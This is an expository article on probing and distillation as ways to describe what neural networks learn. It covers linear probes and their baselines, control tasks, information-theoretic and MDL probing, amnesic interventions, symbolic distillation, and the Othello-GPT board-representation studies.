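# Probing and distillation as ways to describe what a neural network has learned

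## What probes and distillation are, and what would count as a new description

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. To train one, an engineer gives it examples, such as photographs labeled with what they show or sentences with the next word held back, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Engineers choose the form of the function and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Training produces that rule as thousands, millions or billions of numbers, and it can work very well even if nobody can state it.

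Most networks compute in stages, called layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the next turns that list into another, and the last produces the answer. Each number is called an activation, and the whole list that a network computes for one input at one layer is its representation of that input at that layer. Geometrically, a representation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Anyone who has the network can print out every activation for any input, but a printout of two thousand decimals looks much the same whether the input is a photograph of a lion or of a teapot.

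People want to read such printouts partly for scientific reasons. If a network predicts something better than every tool people have designed for the purpose, it has presumably picked up a regularity that people do not know. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility for protein structure and medical imaging. They use the name "microscope AI" for training a network on a body of data and then studying the network to learn about the data.

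The idea appeared some years earlier in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post setting out the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In the post's example, an ordinary user of Google Translate wants the translation, whereas someone using the system as a microscope wants the linguistic knowledge it had to acquire in order to translate. Olah valued the idea mainly as an alternative to AI systems that act in the world and doubted that it could compete with them, but it is of scientific interest even if it can't. The post also quotes an earlier essay in which Olah held that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on".

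That seems right, though the understanding may be disappointing. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone who examined such a network would learn something true about a collection of photographs, but nothing about fish.

Probing and distillation are two ways to describe what a neural network has learned. A probe tests whether a network's representation contains information about a property the researcher chose beforehand. Distillation replaces the network, or part of it, with a model short enough for a person to follow.

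### Probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its usual form. The researcher takes a trained network and freezes it, so that its weights no longer change. The researcher then runs many inputs through it, records the representation $h$ of each at a chosen layer, and pairs each representation with a label $y$ for the property of interest. A small second model, the probe, learns to predict the label from the representation alone. If the probe is linear, its prediction is

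$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ are the only things that training adjusts. Each row of $W$ gives a weighted sum of the activations, one for each possible label, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one. For a numerical property the softmax drops out. For a yes-or-no property a single row is enough, and that row is a direction in the space of representations, often called a concept vector.

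The probe never alters the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a false optimum, and a poor score is not due to bad luck in the fitting. Probes are judged by their accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used to fit them. When a representation is very large, a probe can memorise its training labels without finding a pattern that holds for new examples. The early layers of Inception v3, one of the image classifiers Alain and Bengio studied, have representations of a few million numbers. They therefore gave the probe only a random subset of the activations, or averages over regions of the image.

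A linear probe's score measures how accessible a property is to a weighted sum, not whether the information exists. A layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so it cannot add information about the input. Yet in ResNet-50, a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, Alain and Bengio's probes for the category had an error rate of 99% on the raw pixels and 31% at the last of the network's sixteen blocks. The pixels already contained the category, but in a form that no weighted sum could extract, and the layers rearranged it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by printing a photograph of a lion beside the same file as rows of hexadecimal code.

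One could use a more powerful probe, itself a small network with layers of its own, but its results are harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that when such a probe succeeds, the property may have been in the representation in some tangled form, or the probe may have computed it from other information there. A low score is also ambiguous, because the probe may only have been too simple.

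Even a linear probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, because random mixing of the pixels happens to make digits easier to separate. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score on an untrained copy of the same network or on a control task with arbitrary labels.

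A probe also needs labels, and this limits it in a different way. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do without them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises

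$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, the left-hand term is the error of the rebuilding, and the right-hand term charges for every unit of activity in $z$. The charge pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with a few active features out of a large stock. No one tells it what the features should be. Afterwards a person, or another AI model, looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name for it, so the human judgement that a probe requires at the start comes in at the end. The rewriting also loses something. Sharkey and colleagues report a case in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4, running on representations rebuilt from a stock of 16 million features, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

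### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is often a smaller network. To describe what a network has learned, though, the student must be transparent, meaning that a person can read and follow its whole rule. It could be a short decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), an equation, or a sparse regression (a weighted sum with few terms).

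The procedure is to run the teacher on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and fit the student to those outputs in place of the true answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) both describe the aim as a balance of two terms. With $T$ for the teacher and $g$ for the student, it is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, T) + \lambda R(g)$$

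Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of students the researcher will consider, $L$ measures how far the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, and $R$ measures complexity, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of terms in a formula. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement the researcher will accept for a simpler student. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses two thresholds instead of a sum, so a student counts as an explanation if it is close enough to the teacher on a stated region of inputs and simple enough. The difference is small in practice, but the thresholds make it clear that someone has to decide how close and how simple the student must be.

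A student's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the teacher, which is easy to confuse with its accuracy, or how often it is right. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the teacher is right on 90 of 100 test inputs. The student agrees with the teacher on 95 of them. If all 5 disagreements fall on inputs the teacher gets right, the student gets those wrong and its accuracy is 85%. If all 5 fall on inputs the teacher gets wrong, the student gets those right, because there are only two possible answers, and its accuracy is 95%. A student with 95% fidelity to this teacher can therefore have an accuracy anywhere from 85% to 95%. At the top of that range, the student describes the network slightly unfaithfully but describes the data better than the network does, so the lower fidelity doesn't matter to someone who wants to learn about the data.

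In real cases, too, one measure can improve without the other. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) turns networks for problems in chemistry and materials science into formulas, one layer at a time. Giving the student more capacity could bring it closer to the teacher's internal steps without improving its predictions on new data. The students were generally more compact than the teachers but less accurate.

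Fidelity also depends on where one measures it. A student may follow the teacher closely around one input and badly elsewhere, so *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) scores students separately in three zones at increasing distance from the input. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a student meant to cover every input may smooth over regions where the teacher follows quite different rules. Perfect fidelity is sometimes possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that one can convert any random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, into a single tree that gives identical answers on every input. Their method finds the smallest such tree, but even that may be far too large to read.

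When the student is an equation, it is usually found by symbolic regression. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines this as a search for the form of an equation as well as its constants, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the constants. The most common approach stores each candidate as a tree of operations, then repeatedly alters candidates at random, swaps parts between them, and keeps those that do best. PySR, a widely used program of this kind, returns a list of equations in which each longer one fits better than the shorter ones, and the researcher picks from it. *SymTorch* (2026) describes software that uses PySR to replace one component of a network with an equation, after which the rest of the network can continue training. The equations are not always readable. For one test problem in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), PySR returned $e^{1.2x_3}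 + \sin(x_0 + x_1x_2)$, but for another it returned hyperbolic functions nested more than six deep.

### Labels and vocabulary

Suppose a network predicts an illness from a person's height and weight, and has learned to respond to weight divided by the square of height. Doctors call this quantity the body mass index, but imagine that nobody had thought of it. No one would then have built a probe for it, because a probe needs a label for every example and no such labels would have existed. A researcher could have probed for height, weight and a hundred other things, scored very well on some of them, and still not found the ratio. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that probing can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for.

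An equation search that can use height, weight, multiplication and division might well produce the ratio, even though nobody had proposed it. The basic difference between distillation and probing is that a distilled student can combine its inputs in a way that is new to everyone involved.

It can do so only within its vocabulary, the set of quantities and operations the description may use. Without division and powers, the equation search cannot write the ratio, however long it runs. Neither can a decision tree that tests one measurement at a time. The tree would approximate the curve with a staircase (for example, testing whether weight is above 68 kilograms if height is below 1.70 metres, and above 80 kilograms otherwise), and a reader could easily miss that a single quantity lay behind all the steps. If the ratio were added to the tree's inputs, one split would be enough, but someone would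 have to have discovered the ratio already.

The restriction is explicit in some methods. SINDy, a technique for finding equations that describe how a system changes, picks terms from a library that the researcher supplies. As *SymTorch* notes, SINDy's results can only be sums of those terms, each with its own coefficient. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) builds its equations from base functions that the user defines, such as sines and exponentials. A distilled description can therefore be new only in how it combines the terms and functions that people supply. People supply a probe's labels in much the same way, so distillation and probing differ in degree, though the difference can be large.

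### Four questions to put to a result

A high score from a probe or a faithful student is compatible with having learned very little. How much anyone has learned depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is the property present in the network's representation?
2. Does the network use it?
3. Is it true of the data, and not an artefact of the sample or the method?
4. Is it new to people, and can they understand it?

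A probe tests whether a property is present in a network's representation, provided that the comparison is fair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. They found apparent signs of brain activity because their analysis, of a kind common at the time, made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable. Sparse autoencoders have also yielded features that look meaningful from networks with random weights. In such cases, something in the representation does correlate with the property, but the correlation does not come from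 training.

Use is a separate matter, because a network can carry information that its later layers ignore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among the field's standard errors the habit of reporting that a probe can decode a concept as evidence that the network computes with it. To find out, one has to interfere. If $w$ is the direction that a probe has found, the researcher can delete that direction from the representation,

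$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and let the network carry on from $\tilde{h}$. If its behaviour gets worse, that is evidence that it relied on what the researcher removed. Barez and colleagues add two cautions: the deletion may damage neighbouring information, and unchanged behaviour does not prove that the property was idle, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Distillation has the same difficulty in another guise. Two models can give the same outputs by different internal routes, so a student fitted to outputs alone, even with perfect fidelity, does not settle how the teacher works. Putting the student's equation into the network in place of the part it imitates is a stiffer test, though if the other parts then retrain, they may simply learn to compensate for its errors.

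A property may pass both tests and still be false as a claim about the world, as with the fishermen's fingers, which the classifier did represent and use. Data gathered under other conditions (out-of-distribution data), such as pictures of fish in water, exposes this kind of shortcut. Several incompatible descriptions may also fit the same network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as the field's deeper problem, which statistical corrections do not solve. A distillation procedure will then return whichever description its complexity penalty favours. That description is often a sensible guess, but the data don't rule out the others. Conversely, a student model may misdescribe its teacher and still capture something true about the world, which researchers can check against the data without querying the network again.

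Novelty is the hardest of the four to establish. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, draws what machines know and what people know as two overlapping regions and tries to extract what lies only in the machine's region, with the chess program AlphaZero as the main example. But a result can be new in more than one sense. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face (nine plus five makes two) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. They learned something new about how a network may solve the problem, but nothing new about addition.

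A new description is of little use if nobody can follow it. One student in *Graph Symbolic Distillation* still had 220 coefficients and terms after pruning, so it is technically a formula but perhaps too long for people to follow. Schut treats translating a machine's concept into a form that people can grasp as a separate stage of work, after locating the concept and verifying that it influences the model's behaviour. Someone must also be able to recognise the result as new. According to Sharkey and colleagues, that takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject that the data come from, and few scientists have all three.

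## Grammar in language models: what a probe's accuracy shows

Grammar suits probing because labeled data already exists. The Penn Treebank is a collection of English sentences in which linguists have labeled each word with one of 45 parts of speech (such as singular noun or past-tense verb) and each sentence with a parse tree, a diagram of how its words fit together. Its training portion alone has nearly 40,000 sentences. To study whether a language model has learned grammar, researchers can run these sentences through the model and train a probe to predict the linguists' labels.

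Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trace probing to 2015, when researchers used linear classifiers to predict part of speech, gender, tense and number from word2vec and GloVe vectors. Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single fixed vector, so *light* has the same vector in *a light meal* and *light the fire*. In 2016 several groups, including Alain and Bengio in their work on images and others working on language, began to probe the intermediate layers of deeper networks. ELMo and BERT, language models that compute each word's vector from the sentence around it, appeared in 2018. Linear probes on ELMo predicted the correct part of speech about 97% of the time.

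A parse tree is harder for a probe to predict than a part of speech, because it describes the structure of a whole sentence rather than a property of a single word.

### Parse trees as distances

John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. The chef was out of food, although *store* is right next to *was*. The parse tree links *chef* directly to *was*, while *store* is four links away, through *to*, *ran* and *chef*. The distance between any two words is the number of links between them, and these distances are enough to rebuild the tree, by joining every pair of words that are one link apart.

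Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the same distances among the vectors of ELMo and BERT. A word's vector has to carry much besides grammar, so they did not expect the raw distances to match. They allowed themselves one linear map $B$, the same for every sentence, which can stretch some directions and flatten others. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words, their squared distance after the map is

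$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts only $B$, so that these squared distances come as close as possible to the number of links $d_T$ in the linguists' tree:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j} \left|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \,\right|$$

The outer sum is over sentences $s$, and $|s|$ is the number of words in each. To get a tree for a new sentence, one computes the squared distance between every pair of words and chooses the links that connect all the words with the lowest total distance.

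Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not establish why. Squared distances can at least fit a tree exactly. In one construction, every link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each word's position is found by starting from the top of the tree and moving one unit along every link on the way down to the word. Two words then differ by the links on the path between them, so by Pythagoras's theorem the square of their distance is the number of those links. Likewise, the square of a word's distance from the starting point is its depth in the tree. Hewitt and Manning trained a second map to recover depth, which, unlike the distances between words, shows which of two linked words depends on the other.

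On test sentences, the probe placed 82.5% of the links correctly using layer 15 of BERT-large and 77.0% using ELMo's first layer. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9%. The probe scored 26.8% on ELMo's word vectors before any context was added, so it could not build trees from just any informative vectors. Adding an untrained layer on top, which mixes in context at random, raised the score to 59.8%. The evidence that training produced something tree-like is therefore the gap between about 60% and about 80%, which is much smaller than one might infer from the headline score but still large. The structure was also compact, since letting $B$ keep more than 64 or 128 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions brought no further gain.

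Hewitt and Manning's discovery was about the networks. People had already drawn the trees, but nobody had given one to ELMo or BERT, and nobody had known that a squared distance would recover one. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better, but they kept theirs simple to test one strict claim about the geometry. With a stronger probe, as noted earlier, some of the success may come from the probe itself.

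### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang invented the control task to measure the probe's own contribution. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that *store* might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. Because these labels have no grammatical basis, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives some of their results for part of speech, in percent.

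| Layer of ELMo | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The five rows differ very little on the real labels. The multilayer probe with 1,000 units scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear one, but it can also learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends, a multilayer probe did better on random attachments (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes that score high on both accuracy and selectivity. They found that dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe (it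 switches off random units during training), did not reliably help, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did.

There are two good replies. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although knowing a language partly means having memorised its words. The second reply is in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Each word determines its random tag, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the tags easy to learn.

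Selectivity is thus still informative, but it is better read as a comparison between the grammar and the word identity a probe can extract. If a linear probe reaches only 71% by word-by-word lookup, the remaining 26 points presumably come from vectors that already group words by grammatical role.

Researchers still use this method, with controls chosen to suit each study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to predict whether a hidden state copied from the model's written-out reasoning will recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in AUROC, the probability that a classifier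 ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

### Information and access

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. Suppose that probing measures how much information a representation $R$ carries about a grammatical label $T$. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once one has seen the representation. Since layers cannot add information, BERT's vectors contain no more about grammar than the sentence does. They do not contain less either. Two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so in principle one could work back from the vectors to the sentence. The two amounts are equal, and one knows this before running any experiment.

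The best probe is therefore the most accurate one, however complicated, because a probe's errors can only make it underestimate the grammatical information in the representation. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the probe found grammar in the representation or learned the task itself. A perfect probe would measure only a fact about English, so its accuracy would reveal nothing about BERT.

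They also measured how much word vectors reduce uncertainty about grammar in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A fastText vector, which ignores context, reduces it to 0.39 bits, and BERT's vector reduces it to 0.23. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText on part of speech. BERT did better in every language on the grammatical relation between two linked words, where context matters more, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Part of speech is easy to predict from the word alone, so 97% accuracy on it is weak evidence of what a model has learned from sentences.

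The reply is that ease of extraction matters in itself, as the example of the lion printed in hexadecimal code illustrated. The later layers of a network can do only limited computation, so they can use only information that is easy enough for them to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction precisely, but they do not attempt a definition themselves.

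Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had just proposed a definition. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of many words, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small batch with no help from the representations, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that batch. The probe gives a probability for each label in the next batch, and a label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and go on, in batches that roughly double in size. The total is

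$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first batch, $m$ is the number of batches, and $q_b$ is the probability from the probe trained on all the batches before batch $b$. Each word $j$ has representation $h_j$ and label $y_j$. The message is shorter when the pattern is plain enough for the probe to become accurate after a few batches than when it needs most of the data to reach the same accuracy.

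Message length can distinguish cases that accuracy does not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a multilayer probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on random ones, but the message was 173 kilobits long for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. A second version of the method counts the probe's weights directly and removes unneeded units. It left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. In another comparison, a probe scored 97.8% on the trained ELMo and 95.7% on an ELMo whose upper layers were random, but the messages were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

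Description length and selectivity can rank layers differently. For part of speech, ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's test, but the first has a shorter description length under Voita and Titov's codes. The rankings differ because words are harder to identify from the second layer, which lowers accuracy on the random labels and so raises selectivity. Description length more directly measures how easily parts of speech can be extracted from a layer.

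### Removing the property

A network may not use a property even if a probe can read it easily. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT by removing a property from the representation, as in the deletion described earlier, and measuring how much worse the model's word predictions became. If part of speech matters for predicting a missing word, removing it should make predictions worse. Across their analyses, a property's probe score did not correlate with its importance for the task. This is probably the most damaging result for the early literature, much of which took a high score as a sign that the model relied on grammar.

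Removing information from a model is an imprecise test, because it can damage neighbouring information or miss spare copies. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the encoded information instead of only deleting it, and tests the effect on agreement, the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Changing the information allows a more specific prediction than deleting it, because the model's choice of verb should shift in a known direction and not merely get worse.

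### Linear readout from random features

All these objections take it for granted that a successful linear probe has at least found a linear structure. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, deny even that. Their argument starts from networks with random weights. Suppose that an untrained layer computes a thousand random functions of its input, for instance waves of random direction and frequency. None of them has anything to do with the property $z$ that interests the researcher. Yet a weighted sum of enough random waves can approximate any reasonably smooth function, and finding weights for a sum is exactly what a linear probe does. In symbols, one can write the property as an average over all possible random functions $\psi_\omega$ with suitable weights $\beta(\omega)$, and estimate that average from the $d$ functions the network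 happens to have:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

The expected squared error is at most $K^2C^2/d$, where $K$ limits the size of the random functions and $C$ grows with the complexity of the property. A wide enough layer makes the error arbitrarily small.

A linear probe can therefore be accurate when the property accounts for most of the variation among the vectors. It can also be accurate when the vectors vary mainly for unrelated reasons and the property is one of many things a weighted sum could extract. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to distinguish these cases.

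*Reverse predictivity* runs the probe backwards. An ordinary probe's forward $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the property that a linear formula in the activations explains. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the activations $f(x)$ that a linear formula in the properties explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

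with $W$ and $\mu$ chosen for the best fit. Suppose that two activations out of a hundred are exact copies of two properties, and the other 98 vary just as much but independently. The forward $R^2$ is 1 and the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02. A few properties can never explain more variation than the same number of leading directions contains, so the paper also reports the result as a fraction of that ceiling.

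*Spectral concentration* uses those leading directions, along which the representations vary most. It takes as many of them as there are independent properties, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of their variation is linear in the properties. The third test, *transfer to new conditions*, fits a probe to one kind of data and scores it on another.

Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to show why forward $R^2$ is not enough. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, encoded them using 256 fixed random waves, and fed the waves to small networks of various widths. By a width of about 100, a linear probe could read both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network. They then trained two networks of width 1,024 to output the numbers, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000, but the reverse $R^2$ was 0.9935 with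 the penalty and 0.7841 without it. For untrained networks, reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2. The penalty probably raises reverse $R^2$ because reading a number from a direction with little variation takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the numbers into the directions with the most variation. Spectral concentration was less informative at this width, where even an untrained network scored 0.71.

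Pretrained vision models fall well short of the simulated ideal. The main test used cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, drawn in an underwater style and a Western style, and the properties were the figures' twelve coordinates. For DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, the forward $R^2$ was 0.88, but the reverse $R^2$ was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. In the underwater style, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained one 5%. When a probe fitted to one style was used to predict coordinates in the other, the correlation between its predictions and the true values fell from 0.91 to 0.65 (and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy). On photographs of celebrities with 40 labeled attributes, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7% to 11%. Training clearly increased the share of the representation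 that the probed properties explained, but they were far from dominating it. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest gave the most accurate probes, yet the coordinates explained the smallest share of its variation.

The new tests also have weaknesses. On pictures of single plain shapes, an untrained DINOv3 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61, while the trained one had 0.09. Position and size account for much of the variation in such simple images, so a random network whose representations stay close to the pixels scores well without having learned anything. Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that all three tests are linear, so they give a low score to a property that a network encodes faithfully but along a curved surface.

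A low reverse score would not refute Hewitt and Manning, who never claimed that syntax dominates a word's vector and expected it to occupy only part of the space. It would, however, cast doubt on a claim that the probed direction is one of the main axes by which a model organises its input, or that this direction will keep working on unfamiliar data. Kutluozen and colleagues studied only image models, though they note that their tests apply unchanged to language models.

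### Reading a high or a low score

A high score shows only that a probe of this kind can recover this property from this layer, on data like these. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, similarly hold that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset. If the score is also clearly higher than the scores for an untrained copy of the network and a suitable control, we can conclude that training made the property easier to recover. Showing that the network uses the property requires an intervention. Because people supplied the labels, even a perfect score on parse trees adds nothing to what linguists know about English.

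A low score supports a weaker conclusion than a high one: this probe, with this much data, failed to recover these labels. It can hardly mean that the information is missing, because a layer that represents different sentences differently has lost none of it. The property may lie along a curve. Lee and colleagues cite work that found language models arranging the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction runs from first to last. Or the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels, as happened at first with a network trained on the board game Othello.

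## Othello: the right description was not the first one tested

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. The players take turns placing a disc of their own colour. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can recolour discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game, so working out the position on the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

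Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT only on such lists, taken from 20 million games of random legal moves. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight layers and representations of 512 activations. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it was trained only to predict the next word. Nothing in its training data stated the rules or described the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of all possible games, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

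A short program can work out the position after any sequence of moves, so nobody has to label the positions by hand. Li and colleagues labeled every square as black, white or empty and trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict these labels. The nonlinear probe was a small network with one hidden layer. The table gives each probe's error rate, in percent, at its best layer. The middle row is for a second network, trained on a smaller set of human championship games.

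| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games. It did not do well on the untrained network, so it was not simply computing the position from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

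They then tested whether the network used this information. They picked a disc and adjusted the representation $x$ in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error against $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also use information that the first change doesn't alter. If the network relies on the board, its predictions should now be the legal moves on $B'$. In 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. It fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have learned the right answers for them from its training games.

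### From colour to ownership

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by its colour. Linear probes for colour were right about 75% of the time at best, while linear probes for ownership were right 99.6% of the time.

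The square D5 shows how the two labellings differ. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White can reply at E6, which turns E5 white and leaves D5 black, or at C6, which turns D5 white again.

| Moves so far | Next to move | Colour of D5 | Owner of D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | Black | Opponent |
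| C5, E6 | Black | Black | Player to move |
| C5, C6 | Black | White | Opponent |

If White plays E6, the disc on D5 keeps its colour, but its ownership label changes because the turn passes to Black. If White plays C6, the disc changes colour and the ownership label stays the same.

Suppose that the network tracks ownership. Let $o$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. With $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, the disc's colour is the product $c = s \cdot o$. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum,

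$$f(o,s) = a\,o + b\,s + k$$

and it needs $f$ to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases in which the disc is black are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and their scores add up to $2k$. The two cases in which it is white are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and their scores add up to $2k$ as well. The same number would have to be positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, guesses that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did just that. If so, the network supplied the ownership of each disc, and the probe converted it into colour.

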